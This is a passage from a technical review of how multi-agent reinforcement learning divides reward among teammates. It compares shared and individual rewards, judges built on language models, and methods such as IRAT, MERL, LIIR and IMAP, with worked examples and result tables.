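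The diagnostic covers recipe events but not the division of credit between chefs, so the language model had to find the shared placement reward from the other records and its own trials. In Forced Coordination, the search with the diagnostic and its accompanying instructions scored 87.2, while an otherwise identical search without them scored 37.3. The gap was much smaller in Asymmetric Advantages, where the scores were 380.4 with them and 372.1 without, because the model corrected the recipe problem there without help.

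A simpler method, modelled on the earlier system Eureka, has the language model rewrite rewards without tools after seeing training results. It scored 65.1 in Forced Coordination, almost the same as the equal split. The comparison with the other two searches is uneven, because this one started from the equal split, while they started from rewards for the acting chef only and had to find shared rewards.

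Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once per condition, so chance could account for part of these differences. All their teams had two agents. In a larger team, a designer would have to decide which teammates contributed to an event, since rewarding every agent would add the noise described earlier. The results also apply only to learners that keep agents' rewards separate.

### Having a model judge each agent's contribution

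Sharing a reward can also encourage an agent to do nothing. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a task called Two-Switch, where a door opens once agents have triggered two switches. The team reward gives both agents 1 point per switch, whoever triggers it. If one agent learns to trigger both switches, the other can stand idle and still collect 2 points, though the team takes longer.

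Their method, LCA, uses a language model to judge each agent separately. The model compares the situations before and after a step from one agent's point of view. The prompt tells it to assume that the teammate will act in the team's best interest, so that an agent doesn't earn credit for hesitating or for making up for a lazy partner. These judgments train a network to give each situation a score $\sigma_i$, and agent $i$'s reward for a step is

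$$r_i = \sigma_i(o'^{\,i}) - \sigma_i(o^i),$$

where $o^i$ and $o'^{\,i}$ describe the situation before and after the step, with agent $i$ marked as the one under evaluation.

Agents trained with judgments from GPT-4o reached the best possible return in Two-Switch within 250,000 steps. They learned faster than agents trained on the team reward alone and agents that also received a hand-designed bonus for triggering a switch. But each result averages only three runs, and the reported returns include the hand-designed individual rewards as well as the team reward, so they don't measure team success alone.

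The language model can make mistakes. Asking it the same question several times helps if its errors are random, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. When its answers conflict, the two situations being compared receive similar scores and the reward shrinks toward zero. If each answer is independently right 70 per cent of the time, four answers will be mostly right in 65 per cent of cases, evenly split in 26 per cent and mostly wrong in 8 per cent. In a simulated test at this accuracy in Two-Switch, training with one answer per comparison produced no useful policies, while training with four produced some.

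LCA's reward resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. An agent that stands still always receives zero reward, even if its score changes because a teammate moved. An agent could therefore wait without penalty while its score falls, then move and be rewarded again for the same gain.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can read images to compare agents. The model takes the camera views of two robots and picks the one contributing more to the team. A statistical procedure combines these choices into a score for each robot and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Each robot's score is its potential, which returns to zero at the end of the episode, so the reward keeps the guarantee about equilibria.

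Because the scores add up to 1, they measure only relative contribution. Two robots that are both doing well each receive 0.5, and so do two that are both doing badly. The extra reward can help a learner distinguish a useful robot from an idle one, but the team reward must still show whether the pair is making progress.

MARS-RA got two robots through a doorway without a collision in 52 per cent of attempts, herded sheep with three robots in 68 per cent, and collected balls with four in 46 per cent. The competing methods stayed below 50 per cent on all three tasks. When the same model scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs, learning was less stable and generally less successful. But in five Overcooked kitchens, including Forced Coordination, direct scoring worked about as well as comparison.

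The best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, picked the same robot as a hand-written dense reward more than 70 per cent of the time. Most disagreements occurred when every robot faced a wall. The dense reward is also a proxy and may itself reward the wrong robot, so high agreement with it doesn't establish that the judges chose correctly.

### Teams of language models: individual answers and group outcomes

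A team of language-model agents often receives one reward at the end, for its final answer. The developer can base that reward on how many agents were right, whether the group reached the right conclusion, or both.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested such a blend with COSAC, their method for estimating how much each agent's action changed the team reward. Four small language models answer a multiple-choice science question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The reward is

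$$r(\alpha) = \alpha\, r_{\text{ind}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{cons}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{ind}}$ is the fraction of agents that chose the correct answer. The consensus reward $r_{\text{cons}}$ is the fraction that chose the most common answer if that answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The two parts differ only when the most common answer is wrong. If three of four agents are right, both equal 0.75. If only one is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, $r_{\text{ind}}$ is 0.25 and $r_{\text{cons}}$ is 0.

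All four agents receive this same number, so $\alpha$ determines only what earns a reward. COSAC assigns credit to each agent separately. In one example, the correct answer was A and the agents chose A, D, D and A, for a reward of 0.5. A method that shares credit equally gave every agent an advantage of −0.016, which would discourage right and wrong answers alike. COSAC gave the two correct agents advantages of +0.040 and +0.138, and the two wrong ones −0.109 each.

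| $\alpha$ | Equal credit: average during training | COSAC: average during training | Equal credit: final | COSAC: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (consensus only) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| 1 (individual answers only) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC's lead during training was largest when the reward included consensus, and equal credit finished slightly ahead when only individual answers counted. The rows don't show which blend is best, because each is scored by its own reward, and the individual part gives more credit than the consensus part when a team's most common answer is wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues trained a separate team on each of ten questions, so the results show how fast a team learns one answer but don't show how well it answers new questions.

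### When another agent needs what you know

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) directly compared shared and individual success rewards. In one task, each of four language models receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any of them submits all four numbers in order. The models can send messages, but no one tells them when.

With a shared reward, teams succeeded 93 per cent of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, success fell to 13 per cent. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, and the text used to send it slightly lowers the reward for success. As training went on, more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. The supplier in Overcooked stopped passing onions for much the same reason.

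In another task, the agents searched separate copies of the same maze, and any agent could find the exit alone. Shared and individual rewards worked about equally well. A message about a dead end helps the agents that read it earn their own rewards, and no agent has to rely on information that only another agent has. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so a repeat could change the exact figures, but the gap between 93 and 13 per cent is very large.

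Individual rewards can also outperform a shared reward. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), a study of drone teams, they did better on both success rate and speed.

The gap narrowed when there were many tasks, which made rewards easy to get. With more drones, a shared reward made it harder to tell whether any one drone had helped.

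### Paying the agent whose answer the team uses

In some systems, several language models answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer to submit. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, proved that rewarding only the agent whose answer was picked generally pushes agents in the wrong direction, because an agent can gain by displacing an equally good competitor.

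In one example, a router picks agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's the other 20 per cent. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus what agent 2 would earn alone.

| Who is correct | Agent 1's average pay if only the chosen agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | −0.8 |

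When both agents are correct, agent 1 receives a reward of 0.8, although the team would do just as well without that agent. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the team's chance of success from 100 to 20 per cent but is not penalized.

Giving every agent the team's reward removes this bias but adds noise. A difference reward, which estimates each agent's own contribution to the team's reward, can reduce that noise. With three agents solving school mathematics problems, estimating contributions had no detectable effect on training. With nine agents, training on estimated contributions beat training on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one higher learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on the shared reward ended up clearly worse than before training, compared with none of those trained on estimated contributions.

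In the nine-agent test, agents rewarded only when chosen did nearly as well as those rewarded for their contributions, so the test did not show that rewarding the chosen agent is harmful in practice. The router picked answers at random, which removes the incentive to displace competitors.

A shared reward can still train a fairly large team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent and up to eight specialists, all using the same 120-billion-parameter model, without estimating any agent's contribution. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during reinforcement learning. The result shows that agents don't always need separate credit, but the researchers did not test whether it would have helped.

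Equal credit also allows free-riding, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists as an open problem.

### Combining shared and individual rewards

Several systems give every agent the same reward for the outcome and add individual rewards for things that one agent controls. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives agent $i$ the reward $\alpha r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{loc}}$, where the local part depends on the agent's role. When one model writes code and another writes tests, the team part is the fraction of trusted tests that the code passes. *JADE* (2026) gives all agents the same reward for the final outcome and the same penalty for the resources used to reach it, but penalises only the responsible agent when an output has the wrong format. A planner can therefore earn credit for a good answer that another agent completes,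 while an agent's formatting mistake does not directly lower its teammates' rewards.

A formatting penalty has an obvious recipient, but the reward for a useful message could go to its sender, its reader or both. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards the sender, so an agent can learn to supply information before its teammates have learned to use it. The method gives separate rewards for sharing useful information, for requesting it and for the agent's own final answer, and applies each reward to the part of the text that earned it. Early in training the models rarely ask useful questions, so the method adds a few demonstrations when a request would be the best action.

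## Methods that learn from individual rewards but keep the team's goal

When a designer adds an individual reward to the team reward, agents maximise the total, including any part of it that doesn't help the team. Several methods therefore keep the two rewards separate for at least part of training. The individual reward can then guide agents to their first successes, while the team reward still determines their final behaviour.

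The heavy-box task with $w = 1$, where lifting together earns each agent 10 and collecting items earns 5, is a useful test for these methods. Under the summed reward, agents that initially go to the box 30 per cent of the time learn to stop going.

### One policy trained on both rewards

Changing the weight on the individual reward can help, but sometimes no weight works. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019), Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues trained simulated rovers on weighted sums of the team reward and a penalty for distance to the nearest point of interest. The rovers made no progress at any weight the researchers tried. Their explanation is that a fixed weight can't adapt as the relative importance of the two rewards changes during training.

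Agents can instead train on individual reward first and then on team reward alone. Wang and colleagues tested a version that switched halfway through training in small simulated tasks, and after 20 of 50 million steps in football. Agents end up optimizing the right objective, but they can forget what they learned before the switch. If the team still rarely succeeds, almost every return is zero and nothing reinforces the earlier skills. Errors in the critic and the usual bonus for random exploration keep changing the policy, so the skills can gradually disappear.

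A designer can also shift the weight gradually from individual rewards to the team's. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, did this with a setting called "team spirit", written $\tau$. Each of its five players had its own dense reward $\rho_i$ and trained on $(1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. The developers raised $\tau$ during training, so players learned first from the results of their own actions and later from everyone's. At $\tau = 1$, all players received the same reward, which removed the incentive to compete with teammates. But that reward was still an average of the dense rewards, so team spirit doesn't correct for any difference between those rewards and winning.

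A gradual shift can also come too late. If the agents have learned to go to the box only 2 per cent of the time before $w$ starts to fall steadily from 3 to 0, neither has a reason to return until $w$ drops below 0.04, which leaves only the last 1.3 per cent of the schedule for them to learn to lift the box.

Another approach is to give each agent two critics, one for each reward, and add their advantages. Wang and colleagues call this Multi-Critic. In the box task with $w = 1$, going to the box has an advantage of 2.1 under the team reward and −3.5 under the individual reward. The total is −1.4, the same as the advantage under the summed reward, so the agents still learn to collect items. The totals match in any task, because the expected return from a sum of rewards is the sum of their expected returns. Two critics can make learning easier, since each predicts a simpler quantity, but the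 agents are still learning to maximise the summed reward.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) presents DE-MADDPG, a method with two kinds of critic. A global critic takes all agents' observations and actions as input, while each agent's local critic takes only that agent's own. Each policy follows the sum of the two critics' gradients. Sheikh and Bölöni say this removes the need to choose a weight, but adding the gradients directly amounts to weighting the team and individual rewards equally. Doubling the individual reward would therefore double its influence.

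DE-MADDPG was tested on four simulated bodyguards protecting a VIP among ten bystanders. The team reward penalises threats to the VIP, and the local reward penalises a bodyguard for being too close to the VIP or too far away. In a shopping-mall scenario, an older method trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards finished with a team return of −7.59. Using a separate critic for each reward improved this to −6.27, and two general improvements to how the global critic learns brought it to −4.87. About half of the total gain came from separating the critics. Maximising both rewards made sense because keeping the right distance was part of the bodyguards' job, but it wouldn't make sense if the individual reward were only a proxy.

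Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, change the gradients before adding them. Their method, PCGrad, was designed for networks that learn several tasks at once, and Wang and colleagues apply it to the two rewards. If gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ point in conflicting directions, meaning that $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, PCGrad replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2,$$

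and does the same to $g_2$, using the original $g_1$.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a team gradient of $(1, 0)$ and an individual gradient of $(-3, 4)$. A small step along their sum, $(-2, 4)$, lowers the first parameter and so reduces the team's return. PCGrad changes the team gradient to $(0.64, 0.48)$ and the individual gradient to $(0, 4)$. The new sum is $(0.64, 4.48)$, so a small enough step along it improves both the team's return and the individual return.

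This protection is limited. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that with two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the optimum of the summed objective or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, and neither is necessarily good for the team. In the box task, each agent's policy is a single number, the probability of going to the box. The team gradient raises this probability and the individual gradient lowers it, so PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero. With exact gradients, each agent's probability of going to the box would stay at 30 per cent, and the agents would lift the box together in only 9 per cent of episodes.

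Noise makes exactly opposed gradients unlikely in a large network, but when the gradients aren't exactly opposed, it's harder to say what the method is optimising. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. And if the team has never succeeded, the estimated team gradient is close to zero or mostly noise, so it can't be used to detect a conflict reliably.

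### IRAT: separate policies for the two rewards

Wang and colleagues argue that the two rewards interfere with each other because all these methods train one policy on both. IRAT gives each agent an individual policy $\pi_i$ and a team policy $\hat\pi_i$, each with its own critic. Training repeats four steps:

1. The individual policies play the game. The program records both rewards and the probability that each policy gave to every action taken.
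2. The critics estimate two advantages for each action: $A^i_t$ from individual reward and $\hat A_t$ from team reward.
3. The program updates the individual policy using $A^i_t$, with limits that depend on how much it differs from the team policy.
4. The program updates the team policy using $\hat A_t$ and the same data, correcting for the fact that another policy chose the actions.

Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual policy, so the team policy learns basic skills. Later, another penalty draws the individual policy toward the team policy, so the agents gather data from play that earns more team reward. After training, the agents use only their team policies.

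To update the individual policy, IRAT compares how likely the two policies are to choose the recorded action:

$$\sigma^i_t = \frac{\pi_i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)}{\hat\pi_i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)}.$$

A value below 1 means that the team policy favors the action more. IRAT then calculates two terms. One is the ordinary MAPPO term, $C$, which depends on the update ratio $\eta$ (the action's probability now, divided by its probability when the data were collected). The other replaces the update ratio with the similarity ratio:

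$$S = \mathrm{clip}(\sigma^i_t,\, 1-\xi,\, 1+\xi)\,A^i_t.$$

The objective uses $\max(C, S)$ when $\sigma^i_t \le 1$ and $\min(C, S)$ when $\sigma^i_t > 1$. The aim is to update faster when the individual reward moves the two policies closer together, and more cautiously when it moves them apart.

At the start of an update, $\eta = 1$ and $C$ equals the advantage. The table shows the four cases with $\xi = 0.5$ and advantages of +1 and −1.

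| $\sigma$ | Advantage | $C$ | $S$ | Selected | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1 | 1 | 0.8 | $C$ | Ordinary increase |
| 0.8 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | $S$ | Decrease at 80% of the ordinary strength |
| 1.25 | +1 | 1 | 1.25 | $C$ | Ordinary increase |
| 1.25 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | $S$ | Decrease at 125% of the ordinary strength |

At this point, the new term affects only actions with negative advantages. The individual policy moves away from such an action more slowly if the team policy favors it and faster if the team policy disfavors it, which matches the stated aim. For positive advantages, the rule selects the ordinary MAPPO update. The selection can change in later passes over the same data, once $\eta$ has moved away from 1.

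The clipping can also keep an update from lowering an action's probability when doing so would bring the policies closer together. Suppose $\sigma = 2$, $\xi = 0.5$ and the advantage is −1. The new term is then fixed at −1.5, and it is the minimum. Because the term is constant, the update does not change the action's probability, and only the penalty on the difference between the policies can lower it. In the particle tasks, $\xi$ fell from 3 to 0.5 over training, so at first this happened only when $\sigma$ exceeded 4.

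### Updating the team policy from another policy's data

The team policy learns from actions that the individual policy chose. If the individual policy shoots 40 per cent of the time in some situation and the team policy would shoot 20 per cent, the data contain twice as many shots as they should. IRAT corrects for this with the ratio

$$\hat\sigma^i_t = \frac{\hat\pi_i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)},$$

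which here is 0.5, so each shot counts half as much. The team policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\hat\sigma^i_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\hat\sigma^i_t,\, 1-\zeta,\, 1+\zeta)\,\hat A_t\right)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \hat\pi_i),$$

with $\zeta = 0.2$. The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. If one policy passes 80 per cent of the time and shoots otherwise, and the other does each half the time, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.19.

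Without this penalty, the team policy could miss useful data. For example, if the team policy shoots 30 per cent of the time and the individual policy shoots 20 per cent, the ratio between them is 1.5. This is above the limit of 1.2, so the team policy learns nothing from a shot that leads to a goal. The penalty prevents many such losses by keeping the two policies similar early on.

The ratio corrects only for an agent's own choice of action. The situations in the data, the teammates' actions and the returns that the team critic learns to predict still come from the individual policies. The team update is therefore most reliable when the two policies are similar. The individual policy has a matching penalty, $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_i, \pi_i)$, which grows during training as the team policy's penalty shrinks. In Predator-Prey, $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 over 2 million steps while $\beta$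 fell from 1 to 0.

Once $\beta$ reaches zero, individual reward no longer appears in the team policy's objective, but it still influences which situations the team policy learns from. In the box task, if the individual policies learn to collect items before the penalty draws them back, the team policies will have almost no successful lifts to learn from.

IRAT does not require choosing a weight between the rewards, but it has several other settings to tune. In football, Wang and colleagues used KL weights of at most 0.005, 200 times smaller than in Predator-Prey. In Multiwalker, where two-legged robots carry a package together, they increased $\xi$ during training instead of reducing it. With suitable settings, IRAT outperformed the simpler methods in the particle tasks and learned faster in football.

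Wang and colleagues tested each part of the method in Predator-Prey. Agents found team rewards sooner when the individual update included the similarity-based term. The corrected, clipped team update steadily improved performance. When both KL penalties were removed, the individual policy's performance drifted back toward that of training on individual reward alone, and the team policy improved less as the two policies diverged. The growing penalty on the individual policy prevented this. The fading penalty on the team policy had no obvious effect.

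Predator-Prey is the task where the individual reward is useful, so there was little reason for the two policies to differ. The fading penalty may matter more when the rewards conflict, but these tests can't show whether it does.

### Selecting whole teams by team reward

Khadka and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm to keep the team's goal. In their example with two rovers and two points of interest, rover 1 can reach either point but is closer to point B, while rover 2 can reach only point B. The team succeeds if rover 1 goes to point A. An individual reward for approaching the nearest point sends rover 1 to B. In their test, the summed reward also sent it there. Team reward alone was too sparse for the rovers to learn anything.

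The method, MERL, maintains a population of ten teams. Each team is a neural network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each agent. In each generation, every team plays and is scored by the team reward it earns. The four best teams survive unchanged, and the program creates the others by combining the networks of teams that scored well and making random changes.

Meanwhile, a separate team learns by policy gradient from individual reward alone, using the experience of all the teams. The program periodically copies this team into the population in place of the weakest one. The copy's skills spread to later generations if it earns a high team reward, but selection removes it if it has learned to pursue individual reward at the team's expense. Because MERL never adds the individual and team rewards together, there is no need to choose a weight for them.

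In the main rover experiments, a set number of rovers had to observe each point together. MERL did better than training on either the team reward or the summed reward when that number was one, three or seven, and the other methods got much worse when it was more than three. In one example with three rovers per point, the team trained with MERL split into two groups and observed three of the four points. Rovers trained on the summed reward could find their way to points but didn't gather in groups, and observed none.

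MERL also performed best in a pursuit task where the prey learned to escape. In a deception task, ordinary evolution without individual rewards matched MERL but took longer. In Keep-Away, where agents try to reach a target while an opponent pushes them back, ordinary evolution did slightly better than MERL.

How often the copied teams survived selection helps explain these differences. A team chosen at random would survive 47 per cent of the time. In the pursuit task, copied teams consistently survived more often than that. In the rover and deception tasks, they did so early on, but the benefit faded as their skills spread. In Keep-Away, following individual reward didn't help, but selection by team reward limited the damage by discarding almost all the copied teams.

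Khadka and colleagues counted the steps taken by every team in MERL's population when comparing methods, so MERL didn't benefit from uncounted practice. Wang and colleagues object that storing and evolving a population takes too much computation and memory for many real applications. They also point out that MERL doesn't use good team policies to guide the learning of individual skills. The gradient learner trains on experience from successful teams, but using only individual rewards.

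### Learning the individual reward

The methods so far start with an individual reward that someone has written. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, instead learn a reward for each agent, using two levels of training. At the lower level, agent $i$ trains on the team reward plus a learned individual reward:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\hat r_t + \lambda\, r^i_t(\psi)\right).$$

At the upper level, the program adjusts $\psi$, the parameters of the individual rewards, to increase the team's return. If $\theta_i'$ stands for agent $i$'s policy after its lower-level update, the effect of changing $\psi$ is

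$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i'}\,\frac{\partial \theta_i'}{\partial \psi}.$$

Suppose raising the reward for passing by 1 would make an agent pass 2 percentage points more often after its next update, and each extra percentage point would add 0.005 to the team's return. The team's return would then rise by 0.01, so the program raises the passing reward. If more passing reduced the team's return, the program would lower the reward.

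The team reward therefore corrects the individual reward throughout training. But if the team never earns any reward, the program can't estimate how a change in policy affects the team's return, so it can't improve the individual reward.

*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents LIGHT, a method that extracts rules from recorded games. The rules assign probabilities to actions, so an agent can depart from them. In one StarCraft battle, for example, a rule makes moving the most likely action for a soldier whose health is below 15 or who can't attack.

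LIGHT gives each agent a reward equal to the negative distance between the agent's action preferences and those set by the rules, after a learned transformation. For example, if the rules assign probability 0.8 to moving and 0.2 to attacking, an agent that assigns 0.5 to each receives −0.42, ignoring the transformation. LIGHT averages these rewards over the agents, multiplies the average by a weight and adds the result to the team reward. It also trains each agent's own value estimates on that agent's rule-based reward.

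LIGHT therefore uses a form of summed reward and doesn't guarantee that the team's goal stays the same. A rule that is wrong in some situation continues to penalise agents for doing the right thing. In the experiments, LIGHT outperformed the methods it was compared with, including LIIR, in two food-gathering tasks and in the StarCraft battles with sparse rewards. LIGHT did worse when the rules' preferences were replaced with random ones, so the knowledge in the rules helped. But the "sparse" team reward still gave 10 points for each enemy killed and took away 5 for each soldier lost, so agents could learn something long before they won a battle.

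### IMAP: individual rewards from final outcomes

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2026 version) introduces IMAP, a method that learns individual rewards from final outcomes alone. IMAP compares pairs of completed episodes, such as a win and a loss, and fits rewards that add up to a higher score for the better episode. If one episode's score is 2 points higher than the other's, the model gives it an 88 per cent probability of being the better one.

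Each agent has a learned function $q_i$ that scores an action in a situation and another, $v_i$, that scores the situation itself. The agent's reward for a step is its action's score minus the discounted score of the next situation. For example, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that scores 0.6 and leads to a situation that scores 0.5 earns a reward of $0.6 - 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.105$.

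The learned team reward is a weighted average of these individual rewards. A central critic learns to predict the team reward, while each agent updates its policy using its own reward.

An agent's action can also change its teammates' future rewards, which its own reward leaves out. Bui and colleagues work out when this omission is harmless. For each agent, they define

$$e_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i}\left[q_i(o^i, a)\right] - v_i(o^i),$$

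the difference between the average score of the actions its policy would choose and the score of the situation. If, at every later step, this difference is the same in all states for each agent, then updates based on individual rewards follow the gradient of the learned team score exactly.

The reason resembles the cancellation in potential-based shaping. At each step, an agent's reward subtracts the value of its next situation, and the expected score of its next action adds most of that value back, leaving $e_i$. Suppose agent 1's pass can lead to state X or state Y. If agent 2's difference is 0.2 in both, agent 1 can ignore agent 2's future reward, because agent 1's choice doesn't affect that reward. If the difference is 0.2 in X and 0 in Y, choosing X adds to agent 2's reward, but agent 1's update doesn't count that benefit.

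When the differences vary by at most $\varepsilon$ across states, the error in the update is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the theorem measures error on a scale that accounts for how parameters affect the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, the limit is about $31\varepsilon$, so small variations could matter in long episodes.

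The theorem assumes that the agents learn from complete returns, but the experiments used a common method that relies partly on the critic's predictions, which introduces another source of error. The guarantee also applies to the learned team score, which can differ from the true outcome. Ranking episodes treats a narrow improvement the same as a large one.

Bui and colleagues compared methods that received only the final outcome, using five runs of 10 million steps each. The table gives win rates for two StarCraft battles and returns for two tasks where several agents control parts of one simulated body.

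| Task | MAPPO on the outcome alone | MAPPO with a simpler learned team reward | IMAP with one shared advantage | IMAP with individual advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 18.5% | 25.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |

The full version had the highest average in all nine StarCraft battles of this kind. Most of the improvement came from learning a dense team reward. Giving agents separate advantages added only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, often less than the variation between runs, but it made a larger difference in Hopper.

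Zarov and colleagues note that on earlier StarCraft benchmarks, PPO trained on the team reward alone matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution. But those benchmarks usually provide dense rewards. When agents were rewarded only for the final result, MAPPO finished with a win rate of zero in four of IMAP's nine battles.

### When the team never succeeds

The table compares the problem each method addresses with its costs and assumptions.

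| Method | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | No early feedback | Tuning the weight | The best behavior under the sum is also best for the team |
| Pre-training, then switching | Changed final objective | Forgotten skills | Pre-trained agents succeed often enough to keep learning |
| Shifting the weight gradually | Abrupt switch; noise from teammates early on | Choosing a schedule | Agents haven't settled on poor behavior before the shift |
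| Multi-Critic, DE-MADDPG | Difficulty of predicting mixed rewards | Extra critics | The sum is a suitable objective |
| PCGrad | Conflicting gradients | Two gradients per update | The estimated team gradient is informative |
| IRAT | Interference within one policy | Two policies and two critics per agent; several schedules | Individual policies reach some team successes |
| MERL | Changed objective; tuning the weight | A population of teams | Some teams earn more team reward than others |
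| LIIR | Poorly designed individual reward | Two levels of training | Team returns reveal which rewards help |
| LIGHT | Inefficient early exploration | Recorded games and rule extraction | The rules are useful in the new task |
| IMAP | No feedback before the final outcome | Training a reward model | Episodes have different outcomes |

All the methods that correct an individual reward need information from the team reward. If no episode ever earns any team reward, Multi-Critic adds a team advantage of zero, PCGrad has no real conflict to detect, and IRAT's team policy can only copy the individual policy. MERL then selects teams at random because they all have the same score, LIIR has no information about which rewards help, and IMAP discards every comparison as a tie.

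The individual reward must therefore lead to some successes before the team reward can correct it. A useful reward, such as one for approaching the box, may produce them quickly. But if two agents each go to the box only 2 per cent of the time, they have a 67 per cent chance of never meeting there in 1,000 episodes. Two runs of the same method could then end very differently by chance.

Information can also come from outside the agents' own play. In a rescue task, Lin and colleagues used a language-model judge that rewarded an agent for turning toward the right target, before the team reward showed any progress. But until the team succeeds, the team reward can't be used to check whether such a judge is wrong.

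Demonstrations provide examples of success directly. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them for tasks where the team reward is known but too sparse to learn from. It then trains agents to outperform the policy learned by imitation. IMAP could also use a demonstration, because its reward model learns from stored episodes. One recorded lift, paired with a failed attempt, would give it a first comparison.

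## What the particle-environment experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested IRAT, their two-policy method, in three small simulated tasks, one for each kind of individual reward: useful, misleading and conflicting.

All three tasks use OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, a simulator in which agents and landmarks are circles on a plane. At each step an agent pushes itself in some direction. The simulator keeps 75 per cent of the agent's previous velocity, adds the effect of the push and moves the agent. An agent's size is its radius, so two agents collide when their centers are closer than the sum of their sizes. According to Farama's *MPE*, the documentation for the currently maintained version, agents and landmarks typically start 1 to 2 units apart, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default.

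Wang and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps and compared the team reward each earned. They present the results mainly as learning curves, so the table gives their descriptions of the results instead of scores. "Switching" means changing from individual to team reward halfway through training.

| Method | Predator-Prey (useful) | Spread (misleading) | Attack (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|
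| Team reward only | Learned almost nothing | Learned nothing useful | Learned nothing useful |
| Individual reward only | Second best | Found one landmark of two | Succeeded less often later in training |
| Summed reward | Worse than individual reward alone | Found one landmark | Well below IRAT |
| Switching | Good at first, then forgot | Learned nothing useful | Learned nothing useful |
| Multi-Critic and PCGrad | Between summed and individual reward | Found one landmark | Declined later in training |
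| IRAT | Best | Best | Best by a wide margin |

IRAT also came first when Wang and colleagues repeated the three tasks with a short list of possible moves in place of continuous ones.

### Predator-Prey: a reward for the chase

Five predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles. Each predator is penalized for its distance from the nearest prey and receives a reward of 5 for hitting one. The team receives 20 only when at least two predators hit the same prey. Wang and colleagues added this requirement to make cooperation necessary, since in OpenAI's original version a hit by one predator gives every predator 10.

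The individual reward contains no information about teammates, but it still brings the predators together. With five predators and two prey, at least three predators always have the same nearest prey. If each predator chases its nearest prey, two of them will sometimes hit the same one by chance.

Predators trained on individual reward alone earned more team reward than predators trained on the sum of individual and team rewards. One likely reason is that teammates' actions make the team reward noisy. When two predators make a joint catch, the other three also receive a reward of 20, even if they were heading the wrong way. Such catches are rare early in training, so the team reward adds large, irregular amounts to an individual reward that already encourages the right behavior.

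Multi-Critic did better than the summed reward, probably because each of its critics has a simpler quantity to predict.

The prey in this task move at random, which makes a simple chase more effective than it might be against fleeing prey. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a pursuit task in which the researchers gradually reduced the pursuers' speed. Between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6, teams trained on individual reward fell into a pattern where only one pursuer earned any reward from captures. A reward for chasing can therefore be much less useful against some kinds of prey than others.

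### Whether negative rewards cancel positive ones

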